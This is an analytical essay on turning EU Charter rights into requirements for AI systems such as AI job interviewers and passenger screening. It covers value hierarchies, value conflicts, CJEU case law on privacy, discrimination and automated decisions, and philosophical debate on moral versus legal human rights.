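This goes somewhat too far. Employers have to compare applicants, and the same problem affects traditional tests and scored interviews, as is accepted in the analysis. There is also a case for structure. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment on AI interviewers, used a format focused on specific competencies. Earlier research had found this format fairer and sometimes better at predicting job performance. A freer conversation gives applicants more control over how they present themselves, but it also lets an interviewer's prejudices have more influence.

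The technology has changed too. The analysis assumed an algorithm that measured faces, voices and word choice but couldn't grasp an applicant's story. The interviewer in *Skin-Deep Bias* runs on a language model, responds in real time and can clarify its questions. Language models can follow a story about a difficult month at work and ask sensible questions about it, so the objection that machines don't understand the answers is now much weaker. But applicants still may never see the interpretation that decides their application, so they can't correct it.

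The second step is to test designs with applicants. Van der Ploeg built a series of mock AI interviews in which the researcher played the AI. In the last version, participants answered three questions on video, then read a transcript and the system's supposed interpretation, and could correct both. They liked being able to make corrections, but felt that the text had lost much of what they had expressed through voice and gesture, and that the feedback came too late to help them during the interview. They also saw advantages over ordinary interviews, such as being able to re-record an answer. One participant found a computer less intimidating than a recruiter.

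Van der Ploeg derived three requirements from this work: the interview itself should include feedback, employers and applicants should know what the system can and can't do, and applicants should be able to reach a human when something goes wrong. The evidence is thin, as only three design students tried the last version, and two of them had tested earlier ones. A human also played the AI, so the tests couldn't show what happens to the meaning of an answer when a real system turns it into a number. The requirements are best treated as hypotheses for a larger trial.

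A much larger experiment supports part of the case for AI interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to human recruiters or AI voice agents. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, although technical glitches disrupted about 7% of its interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, possibly for convenience, although applicants rated it as less natural. Apparently many people don't think they need a human interviewer to present themselves well. But human recruiters assessed all the interviews and made the decisions, so the experiment supports letting an AI ask the questions but offers no evidence on letting one score the answers.

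The third step is to write requirements that the tool can fail. The table shows one possible set.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Applicants can correct how the system interprets them | After each answer, the system displays its interpretation and the applicant can change it | At least 90% of trial applicants agree that the final summary and score reflect what they meant |
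| Freedom | Applicants don't have to play a part for the machine | Applicants see the criteria before they begin | Applicants describe themselves the same way whether they expect an AI or a person to assess them |
| Equality | Scores don't depend on an applicant's group or on proxies for it | The system scores only job-related content and ignores face, accent and tone of voice | Actors of different sexes, ages and accents give identical answers and receive the same scores |
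| Solidarity | Unusual circumstances get a hearing | A person with the power to overturn a rejection reviews it on request | Reviewers find and correct errors that the team has planted |
| Privacy | The employer keeps no more data than it needs for hiring | The system deletes recordings and scores once the company fills the post | An audit a month later finds none |

The figure of 90% is arbitrary, and the team would have to agree on one with its stakeholders. The second test borrows the design of Goergen and colleagues and needs a large trial. In a representative sample of Americans, they found a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between people expecting an AI and people expecting a human. Detecting a difference that size with the usual 80% probability takes about 175 people in each group. A trial with twenty applicants would probably miss it, and the system would pass because the trial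 was too small.

Other research supports some of the requirements. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse is a professor, advises employers to disclose their criteria and to audit their systems regularly for distorted behaviour. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. However, Van der Ploeg points out that if disclosure helps applicants understand the system, they can game it as well as represent themselves better.

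Suppose the first test fails. Applicants accept the written summaries but keep saying that the teamwork score misrepresents them, and no redesign helps. Aizenberg and van den Hoven would then have the team trace the failure up the hierarchy, from the score to self-representation, freedom and dignity, and accept that this use of AI would be harmful. They compare this to certification standards for cars and bridges. The company could drop the score and keep the AI interviewer, with recruiters judging the answers as they did in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. That would take recruiters more time, since eWeek reports that they needed about twice as long to review notes from the AI's interviews as from human ones.

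The option not to build is probably the weakest part of the procedure in practice, though it is the strongest on paper. By law, a bridge that fails certification can't open. But the team building a hiring tool usually works for a company that makes its money by selling it, and the hierarchy gives nobody the power to stop the sale.

### Where the procedure breaks down

Conflicts between values are the most obvious difficulty. To find out whether the hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the team needs to know who is disabled, but privacy is a reason not to ask. This problem is common, and He et al. name missing data on sensitive characteristics as one obstacle to fair hiring algorithms. The tree doesn't resolve the conflict, because both privacy and non-discrimination lead up to dignity.

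Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such conflicts. A team can put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. It can respecify a value, for example by asking volunteers for sensitive data and using the answers only to test the tool. Or it can look for a new design that avoids the conflict. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's example of the last approach, the Oosterschelde barrier in the Netherlands. The dam originally planned would have protected the land from floods but destroyed a saltwater ecosystem. Engineers instead designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protects both.

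Most conflicts can't be solved so neatly. Comparing values on a common scale works only if someone can say how much privacy a given amount of equality is worth, and setting minimum levels only shifts the argument to what those levels should be. Van de Poel warns that when stakeholders bargain over the answer, the result may reflect the views of the powerful. Sometimes people can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons. For example, an employer might accept human review to avoid lawsuits, while a union might want it for the sake of dignity.

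Software can find some conflicts between values early. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns values into formal rules that a program can check for contradictions, and tries the method on a network of medical body sensors. This is useful in a system with hundreds of rules, but it works only after people have decided what the values mean, and it can't detect a conflict with a value they left out.

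Even a single value can have several valid specifications. In van de Poel's 2013 example of chicken farming, animal welfare becomes a norm of enough living space and then a minimum floor area per hen. Someone who thinks welfare consists in natural behaviour might care more about perches and litter. Delft Design for Values (2018) criticised the 2013 chapter for underestimating this choice between conceptions of a value. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, similarly argue that a social media platform for deliberative democracy would need a different design from one for direct democracy. The hierarchy records which conception a team chose, but has no rule for choosing one.

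A tool can therefore meet every requirement and still fail to promote the value. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) explains that a system either fulfils a norm or doesn't, but can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree, and that the norms people write may not promote the value they had in mind. In the hiring example, applicants might approve summaries they haven't read properly because they want to finish the interview. The tool would pass the first test, but applicants would have no more control than before over how they appear to the employer. Somebody has to keep checking whether the norms promote the value after the tool is in use.

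The last weakness comes from the choice of the four values. Aizenberg and van den Hoven highlight seven articles of the Charter, whereas Lewis and colleagues suggest that the AI Act may affect the rights in all fifty articles that contain them. A short list is easier to work with, and it still covers some of what the justice title protects, since freedom and solidarity both call for transparency and a way to contest decisions. But the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 gives a job applicant more than a way to ask the employer to reconsider a score, because an independent tribunal can overrule the employer.

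The table of requirements has this gap. The person who reviews a rejection works for the company that made it. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would need evidence, such as the recording, the score and other applicants' scores, but the privacy requirement makes the system delete all of it as soon as the company fills the post. A team working only from the four values would count the deletion as a success. With Article 47 in the tree, the team would more likely keep a sealed record until the deadline for legal action passed, and give applicants written reasons they could take to court. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that organisations should track errors and complaints while a system is in use, and that regulators and affected communities need enough information to test whether the safeguards work. Adding a justice branch to the tree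 would be simple and would let the team see the conflict between deletion and remedy before any evidence was lost.

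## How courts interpret and apply Charter rights

Most Charter cases begin in a national court. If the outcome depends on what EU law means, or on whether an EU law is valid, the national judge can put questions to the Court of Justice (CJEU) and wait for its answer, called a preliminary ruling. The national court, not the Court of Justice, then decides the dispute. It must follow the ruling, which also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

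Judges ask a fairly fixed series of questions about a Charter claim, and the claim can fail at almost any of them. They ask whether the Charter applies, whether it binds the defendant, and whether the relevant article gives the claimant a right. If it does, they ask whether someone has interfered with that right and, if so, whether the interference is justified.

### When the Charter applies, and to whom

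Under Article 51, the Charter binds the EU's own bodies in everything they do, but member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The leading case is *Åkerberg Fransson*, from February 2013. Sweden's tax authority made a fisherman pay a surcharge for giving false information in his tax returns, and a prosecutor then charged him with tax offences over the same returns. He relied on Article 50, which forbids trying or punishing a person twice for the same offence. The Court held that the Charter applied because it covers every situation governed by EU law, and some of the unpaid tax was VAT, which EU law obliges states to collect. It rejected the argument of several governments that the Charter did not apply because Sweden had not introduced its penalties to implement EU law. The Court left the Swedish judges to decide whether the surcharge amounted to a criminal punishment, because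 Article 50 would prevent the prosecution only if it did.

This broad reading agrees with the Charter's official Explanations, which began as the drafters' notes on each article. Under the note in FRA's *Article 51*, states are bound when they act "in the scope of Union law". There still has to be some EU law on the matter. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a treaty article that only empowers the EU to legislate doesn't make the Charter apply, but a directive or regulation adopted under that power can. For automated systems, the relevant EU law is usually the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most computer processing of personal data. The main gap in the Charter's coverage is activities outside EU law, such as much of national security.

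A person who relies on the Charter against a company has to show that the particular article has horizontal effect. The Court has decided this article by article, as three cases about employers show.

*Association de médiation sociale* (AMS), decided in January 2014, concerned a French association with well over a hundred employees. French law excluded most of them from the head count because they were on subsidised contracts, so the association fell below the threshold for staff representation. The Court found that this exclusion breached an EU directive on consulting workers, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private employers. Article 27 of the Charter did not impose such a duty either, because it promises consultation only "in the cases and under the conditions" that other laws provide. Article 27 is easy to turn into a design requirement, but workers cannot enforce it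 against a company in court unless other legislation gives them a right to consultation.

*Egenberger*, from April 2018, reached the opposite result. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to a Protestant welfare organisation in Germany for a job preparing a report on racial discrimination. The advertisement required church membership, and the organisation did not interview her. The Court held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 is complete in itself, so she could rely on it against a private employer, and German courts had to set aside any conflicting national rule. Under Article 47, she could also insist that a court, and not only the church, examine whether the job really required church membership.

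In *Bauer* (November 2018), two widows asked their late husbands' employers, a city and a private businessman, to pay for annual leave the men had not taken. German law treated the leave as lost when the worker died. The Court held that Article 31(2) gives every worker an unconditional right to paid leave and leaves only details, such as its length, to legislation. Both widows could therefore claim the money from their husbands' employers.

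All three cases depend on whether an article is mandatory and complete enough for a judge to apply without further legislation. Courts apply freedom of expression directly against the state, and a claimant's position is uncertain only against a company. Lewis and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write that most Charter rights lack direct effect unless other directly effective laws already protect them, and give freedom of expression as an example. The uncertainty about claims against companies matters less in AI disputes than one might expect, because the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws already bind companies, and judges interpret those laws in light of the Charter.

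### Rights, principles and the texts behind them

Some Charter articles contain only principles. A person can claim a right, but under Article 52(5) courts can consider a principle only when they interpret or review a law that implements it. The Explanations, which FRA's *Article 52* reprints, add that principles give nobody a direct claim to "positive action" by the authorities. They list the articles on the elderly, people with disabilities and the environment as examples of principles, and describe the articles on gender equality, family life and social security as containing elements of both rights and principles.

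The Charter doesn't specify which of its articles individuals can enforce, so people sometimes find out only when they lose in court. In *Glatzel* (2014), a German driver with poor sight in one eye challenged the EU eyesight standards that barred him from holding a lorry licence. He relied partly on Article 26, which covers the integration of people with disabilities. The Court reviewed the standards but held that Article 26 cannot by itself give individuals an enforceable right.

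The Explanations are not law, but *Exploring the limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* points out that both the Treaty on European Union and Article 52(7) of the Charter require judges to give them "due regard".

The Explanations also list the Charter rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, including life, liberty, private life, expression and property. Judgments of the Strasbourg court help to determine what these rights mean under the Charter, and a legislator who limits one of them must meet the Convention's conditions. The list also includes the right to a fair hearing, but the Charter's version is wider. The Convention guarantees a hearing only in disputes about civil rights and obligations or criminal charges, while Article 47 of the Charter covers any right that EU law gives. The list does not include data protection, non-discrimination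 or any article from the solidarity title.

Article 53 addresses the opposite risk, that the Charter might lower existing protection. According to *Overview of Charter rights*, it maintains the level of protection that other human rights instruments provide. It does the same for national constitutions, but within a limit that the Court set in *Melloni*, decided on the same day as *Åkerberg Fransson*. An Italian court had convicted Stefano Melloni in his absence, and Spain's constitution offered people in his position more protection than EU law did. The Court held that Spain could not refuse to hand him over on that ground, because EU rules on arrest warrants had already fixed a common standard. National courts may protect a right more strongly than the Charter does only if this doesn't undermine the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law.

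### Testing a limit on a right

Most Charter rights allow limits that meet the conditions in Article 52(1): a basis in law, respect for the essence of the right, a genuine aim, and proportionality. According to the Explanations, the drafters based this wording on an April 2000 judgment on milk quotas. A limit is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the benefit justifies the harm to the right. The Court is stricter about limits on the rights to private life and personal data protection, and accepts only what is "strictly necessary".

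The Court decided *Digital Rights Ireland* on proportionality in April 2014. A 2006 directive had required telecoms companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The Court found that this left the essence of privacy intact, because the companies did not keep the content of the communications. The records were also suitable, since they help the police investigate serious crime. But the directive failed on necessity. It covered practically the whole population without requiring any connection to a crime, set no objective limits on the authorities' access, and did not make them ask a court or other independent body first. The Court declared the whole directive invalid. It objected mostly to the missing limits rather than to data retention itself, which helps explain why Belgium kept trying with narrower laws.

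*Schrems I*, decided in October 2015, concerned the essence of a right. Max Schrems, an Austrian, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that companies in the "Safe Harbour" scheme protected data adequately. The Court struck down that decision. It held that rules giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromise the essence of the right to private life. It also held that rules giving people no legal way to see, correct or erase their data compromise the essence of the right to a remedy. When a law compromises the essence of a right, the Court does not weigh the law's security benefits, because no aim can justify it.

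The distinction between the content of communications and records of them looks weaker now than it did then. The Court accepted in 2014 that such records, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. As software gets better at drawing those conclusions, it matters less that nobody has read the messages.

### Passenger screening from start to finish

In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the Court of Justice applied the whole test to an automated system. When someone books a flight, the airline records their name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage in a passenger name record, or PNR. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight into or out of the EU, and lets member states include flights within the EU. Before passengers arrive or depart, the unit's computers compare the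 records with databases and with pre-determined criteria. An official then reviews anyone the computers flag.

Belgium put the Directive into national law in December 2016 and extended the system to other kinds of transport within the EU, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The Ligue des droits humains, a non-profit association, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law in July 2017, and that court referred ten questions to the CJEU in October 2019. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines how far the case was "strategic", meaning that the association sued to change the law in general. The association didn't need to find a passenger whom the system had harmed.

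The Charter clearly applied, since Belgium was implementing EU directives. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the CJEU repeated that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with Articles 7 and 8, whatever the authority does with the data and whether or not anyone suffers inconvenience. The interference was serious because the system was "continuous, untargeted and systematic". Taken together, the records could reveal people's relationships, finances, diet and health. The data of anyone who flew at least once every five years might stay in the database indefinitely.

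The Court then considered whether the interference was justified. The Directive provided a legal basis, and the Court assessed whether it was precise enough as part of the proportionality test. It found the essence of the rights intact because the records mainly concerned air travel and the Directive bans processing data that reveal matters such as ethnic origin, religion or health. It also found the aim of fighting terrorism and serious crime important enough to justify even a serious interference.

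The system's suitability was less obvious. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the computers flagged were false alarms. The Court still accepted the system because it had identified some passengers who did present a risk, but held that its suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly.

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because even good software produces mostly false alarms when the people sought are very rare. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 deserves a closer look, and the software finds every such person but also flags one innocent passenger in 2,000. Out of 10,000 passengers, it would flag about six, five of them innocent, even though it judged 99.95% of passengers correctly. But the Court didn't do this kind of calculation or set a maximum error rate.

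Most of the judgment was about necessity. When a law can be read in more than one way, the Court prefers a reading that is consistent with the Charter. It applied this rule throughout the Directive and narrowed it at many points.

| Subject | The Directive's wording | The Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "General remarks" in a booking | All available information, including details of unaccompanied children | Only the listed details about those children |
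| Offences | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Only crimes that are serious in practice and have at least an indirect link to air travel |
| Flights within the EU | All of them, if a state wishes | All of them only during a genuine terrorist threat, otherwise selected routes or airports |
| Databases for comparison | Any "relevant databases" | Only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert |
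| Retention | Five years for every passenger | Six months, and longer only where objective evidence points to a risk |

Because the Directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the Court also inferred that the units may not use self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. It further reasoned that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone. The human review would then be pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47.

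The ruling doesn't ban all machine learning. If engineers train a model once, freeze it and have people review it, the model doesn't change its own criteria, so the argument from the word "pre-determined" may not apply. The argument from opacity might still apply, since freezing a neural network doesn't make the reasons for its outputs easier to find. The word "pre-determined" comes from one directive on air travel, but the opacity argument rests on Article 47, which protects every right that EU law gives, so it could also come up in cases about credit or hiring. The Court has left open how much explanation would satisfy Article 47.

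Several of the other safeguards resemble design requirements. The criteria must not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage, even indirectly, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The units must review the criteria regularly to reduce false alarms, document the processing, and give the human reviewers objective standards. If a reviewer and the computer disagree, the reviewer's result takes precedence.

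A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

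The Court took this last rule from *ZZ*, a 2013 case about secret evidence in immigration, and similar disputes continue. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes how Hungarian security agencies can declare a foreigner a threat without explaining why to the person or to the immigration office, which must follow their opinion. Hungary considers it enough that judges can read the file. Matevžič, who works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has fought this practice for seven years, objects that a judge's access doesn't help people answer allegations they have never seen. She presents the *Bukla* ruling as the latest to reinforce their right to know. The case involves no algorithm, but an official who must follow an unexplained opinion is in much the same position as one who must follow an opaque score.

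FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19* reports that the Court upheld the Directive but found much of Belgium's implementation incompatible with EU law. EU law prohibits keeping every passenger's data for five years, screening all flights within the EU when there is no terrorist threat, and using the data for border control. After six months, the passenger information unit may not approve its own disclosure of full records. If the national court finds the Belgian law illegal, it cannot postpone the effects of that finding, but national law determines whether the police may still use evidence they obtained under the Belgian law.

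Critics wanted the Court to strike down the Directive. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) called the result regrettable. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* asks why the Court saved the Directive when it had cut back almost every central part of it, yet still upheld indiscriminate surveillance. The objection is good, especially on retention, where the Directive plainly specifies five years. Saving the Directive also made the law harder to find. An engineer who built the screening system from the Directive's text alone would have built an unlawful system.

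### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

In disputes with companies, courts tend to decide the case under the GDPR, with the Charter in the background. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *SCHUFA*, from December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say it had made no decision.

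*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, concerned the explanation that people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after a credit agency's automated check, although, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, her credit score was good. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for instance, explain how different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. National law cannot require that the trade secret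 always prevail.

These rulings have been slow to help people in Germany. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, credits the Court with three judgments in 2023 and 2025 that set limits on credit agencies and strengthened people's right to information. Her title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness in German Schufa case law", plays on the EU principle that national procedures must not make EU rights excessively hard to use. Germany's top civil court then ruled in October 2026 that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The court named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

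Courts are still receiving other questions about Article 22. *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (MLex, 2025) describes an Austrian case about an online shop that automatically refuses some customers the option to buy now and pay later. Regulators also enforce the article with fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an 825 million euro fine against Uber.

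### What judgments offer a designer

A court's decision binds the losing side, unlike the outcome of a design workshop. A court can also strike down a law, order a company to explain a score or award money. It has to publish its reasons, so later claimants can use them and designers can see which facts mattered. From *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, for instance, designers can learn that a scoring system must be able to produce an explanation for each person, and that publishing the formula is not enough.

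But the answers come late. The Court struck down the data retention directive after eight years and the Safe Harbour decision after fifteen. The CJEU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) covers two cases about when states must pay for their courts' mistakes, and one is an extreme example of delay. The airline Air Atlantis dismissed its staff when it closed in 1993, and in 2009 Portugal's Supreme Court rejected their claim without consulting the Court of Justice. In September 2026 the Court of Justice suggested that this mistake was serious enough for damages, but a Portuguese court still has to decide. In the other case, a Romanian farmer could not get damages on the same basis, because the farm subsidy rules he relied on protect the EU's budget and give no rights to individuals.

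Judges can also answer only the questions brought to them. McDermott (2026), in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*, reports on the first generative AI case to reach the Court, a copyright suit by Like Company against Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. The Hungarian court also asked whether training language models on such material is lawful. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser, whose opinions don't bind it, calls the training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway, but if the judges follow him, they need not answer a question that matters to AI developers across Europe.

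A Bulgarian case over an unpaid phone bill is an early test of the AI Act's right to an explanation. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a telecoms company sued a customer, who argued that its automated billing fell under Article 86 of the Act. The Bulgarian court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. One of them, in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether customers have a right to know how the company generated its invoices and what data it used. Billing is an unusual subject for an early case, since the Act is mainly concerned with systems that decide about things like jobs, credit and benefits.

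A ruling can also affect people who had no part in the case. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns that a judgment about online platforms' responsibilities could cause "collateral damage" to free expression. A design team can at least invite such people to a workshop, though it may also overlook them.

For an engineer, the most serious limitation is that the Court mostly reviews laws. In *Ligue des droits humains* it set rules for screening software without examining any particular program. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that public authorities can make AI decision systems fit for the rule of law if they define a good deal in advance. Case law helps them decide what to define, but rarely supplies a number. An engineer can't learn from it how many false alarms are too many, or how long an official should spend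 on each one. Product regulators can't yet fill this gap because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, experience of testing products against fundamental rights is extremely rare.

### How the four values fare in court

The four values' record in court differs greatly from their ranking in Aizenberg and van den Hoven's tree. Freedom has had the most success in disputes about data, where courts have used Articles 7 and 8 to strike down a directive and a Commission decision. Equality is also strong, because people can invoke Article 21 even against a private employer. Article 1 calls dignity "inviolable", but judges seldom rest a decision on it alone. The best-known exception is *Omega*, a 2004 case about a laser game.

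Solidarity is clearly the weakest title, largely because of how the drafters worded its articles. Six of the twelve, including those on collective bargaining, unfair dismissal, social security and health care, grant their rights in line with "national laws and practices". Outside this title, only the freedom to conduct a business has the same phrase. When a judge uses such an article to review national law, the standard therefore depends partly on national law itself. Some of the articles are also wholly or partly principles, and because none of the title's articles has a counterpart on the list of Convention rights, judges have less Strasbourg case law to draw on.

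The right to paid leave is one of the few in the solidarity title that a person can enforce against a private employer. Article 31(2) gives every worker this right without referring to national laws, and EU legislation had already set a minimum of four weeks.

*Bauer* is of little help to people denied a benefit by an algorithm. Under Article 34, the EU only "recognises and respects" an entitlement to social security, and other laws set the rules for it. Claimants would probably do better to argue that the authority misused their data, discriminated against them or gave them no effective way to challenge the decision. A Dutch court relied on the right to private life when it stopped the welfare fraud detection system SyRI in 2020.

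## How moral and legal interpretation of a right differ

In their introduction, Aizenberg and van den Hoven contrast legal interpretation of human rights "through, for example, case law" with "the notion of human rights as embodying particular moral and social values", and choose to work with the values.

The High-Level Expert Group made a similar distinction in its 2019 Guidelines, under the heading "Fundamental rights as moral and legal entitlements". As legally enforceable rights, fundamental rights fall under the first part of trustworthy AI, that it must be lawful. But people also have these rights because of their moral status as human beings, whatever the law provides. In this sense, the rights support the second part, that AI must be ethical. The group wanted both readings partly because the Charter applies only in limited areas, so a purely legal reading would leave gaps.

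For the Expert Group, the moral and legal readings of a right both concern *entitlements*, so a person has a claim to something under either. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's moral reading instead concerns *values*, which a design can support to a greater or lesser degree.

The table compares a court's reading of a right with a design team's.

| | Court | Design team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this law or act breach this right? | What must this system be like to respect the value behind the right? |
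| Who has authority | Judges, with the Court of Justice having the last word on EU law | Nobody by office; in practice the team, its stakeholders and whoever pays for the product |
| Whom the answer binds | The parties, and other courts that face the same issue | Those who agree to adopt it |
| What starts the inquiry | A dispute that somebody brings | A plan to build something |
| How conflicts end | A proportionality test, and a core that no aim can override | Discussion, minimum levels, or a new design that avoids the conflict |
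| What counts as an answer | A judgment with reasons drawn from texts and past cases | A requirement that engineers can build and test |
| What follows a breach | Annulment, an order or damages | A redesign, or a decision not to build |

Most of these rows describe differences in procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether the moral and legal readings also differ in content, so that a right could demand one thing morally and another legally even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Sartor, in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, points out that the law and the ethics of AI address the same domain, and argues that fundamental rights are central to both.

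### Whether legal rights copy moral ones

A legal human right can differ from a moral right, so a designer can't safely ignore the law and work from the moral right alone. That would be safe if, as the simplest view holds, a legal human right were just a moral right written into law.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls this the "Mirroring View" and rejects it in his 2013 book on international human rights law. Buchanan (2017), in *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, complains that most philosophers write "human rights" without making clear whether they mean moral or legal ones. People have moral human rights simply because they are human, while legal human rights are those in the international legal system. He sees legal human rights as instruments that serve several moral aims, only one of which is giving effect to a matching moral right.

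A legal right to health care, for example, can oblige a state to build hospitals and train doctors. According to a critical review of his book *The Heart of Human Rights*, Buchanan argues that concern for any one person's health could never justify duties on that scale, so the benefit to everybody else has to be part of the reason.

The Charter has provisions of this kind too. Article 8 requires an independent authority to supervise the use of personal data. It would be odd to claim that people had a moral right to such an authority before any law on the subject, but creating one makes sense because individuals can't inspect a company's servers. A design team that looks only for the value behind Article 8 will probably settle on privacy and overlook supervision.

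Buchanan thinks international human rights law has two main functions: to secure the conditions for a decent life and to affirm everyone's equal basic status. He illustrates the difference with Martin Luther King's letter from jail in Birmingham, in which King describes trying to tell his young daughter why she could not go to an amusement park. Buchanan finds it wildly implausible that the ban deprived her of the chance of a decent life. It was wrong because it marked black people as inferior. A design team can miss this kind of wrong if it measures only material harm. Suppose an AI interviewer makes applicants with foreign accents repeat every answer. They may get jobs as often as other applicants, but the tool still treats them as second-class.

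The reviewer replies that hardly anyone holds the Mirroring View in the form Buchanan attacks, since many legal rights obviously have no moral counterpart. For example, someone selling a house in England may use the buyer's deposit towards another purchase. Nobody has a moral right to do that, but the rule makes the property market work better. The reviewer also objects that Buchanan relies on the ambitious language of UN committees, whose opinions aren't binding, and neglects the judgments of human rights courts. Under the European Convention, nobody can demand that the state spend a certain sum on police. But if someone disappears and state agents probably kidnapped them, the police owe the missing person an effective investigation. The reviewer thinks the rights that courts enforce stay very close to moral ones.

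This reply is stronger for the Charter than for most of the law Buchanan discusses, because a court enforces the Charter. The reply doesn't cover everything in the Charter, though. The legal right to paid annual leave, which the Court of Justice enforced in *Bauer*, is much firmer than any moral human right to a holiday. So the moral reading of a right isn't always the more demanding one.

### Values are not yet rights

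In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that human rights law exists to give effect to moral human rights, so far as individual legal rights are a suitable means. Like Buchanan, he doesn't think the list of legal rights should simply mirror morality. Morality may require couples to share the housework fairly, but the law should not enforce that. The law may also create a right that matches no moral right, if doing so helps people comply with existing moral rights. The two philosophers disagree about the standard for judging the legal list, which for Tasioulas is moral rights and for Buchanan is a wider set of moral aims.

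Tasioulas also distinguishes human rights from the values that ground them, which are dignity and universal human interests such as health or friendship. This distinction is awkward for Design for Values. A right exists only where such a value is enough to justify an obligation towards every human being, and that obligation must be possible to fulfil, not excessively burdensome, and compatible with people's other rights.

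Obligations differ from values. A person has an obligation whether or not they care about it, and ordinary considerations such as convenience seldom outweigh it. Breaking it without an excuse is wrong, and where a right is involved, breaking it wrongs a particular person.

Suppose a recruitment tool gives 95 out of 100 rejected applicants a clear explanation but fails with the other five because their files are too unusual. A team that treats transparency as a value can report a score of 95% and ask whether the last five are worth the effort. If each applicant has a right to an explanation, the company has wronged those five people. It owes them an explanation by some other route, such as a call from a recruiter, unless that would be impossible or unreasonably burdensome.

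Aizenberg and van den Hoven's sentence suggests the first approach. The norms in their values hierarchy partly support the second, but the diagram doesn't distinguish norms that the system must fulfil for every person from those it should fulfil as often as possible. The Expert Group's word "entitlements" is better on this point. A team could fix the diagram quite easily by marking the norms it owes to each individual and not averaging them across people.

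Lawyers don't necessarily do better. Tasioulas's main complaint is that human rights *law* has drifted from rights towards interests and aspirations. He says his work as a World Bank consultant on the right to health made the problem clear to him.

### Judges who reason morally

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas connects the moral and legal readings of a right. In his essay on human dignity and the "realistic utopia" of human rights, he describes dignity as the concept through which universal morality enters the law. In his account, people who are humiliated protest, and over time lawmakers turn their protest into rights that others can claim too. For Habermas, human rights have moral content but are also meant to take legal form. Tasioulas reports him as holding that affirming a moral human right already gives some reason to make it constitutional law.

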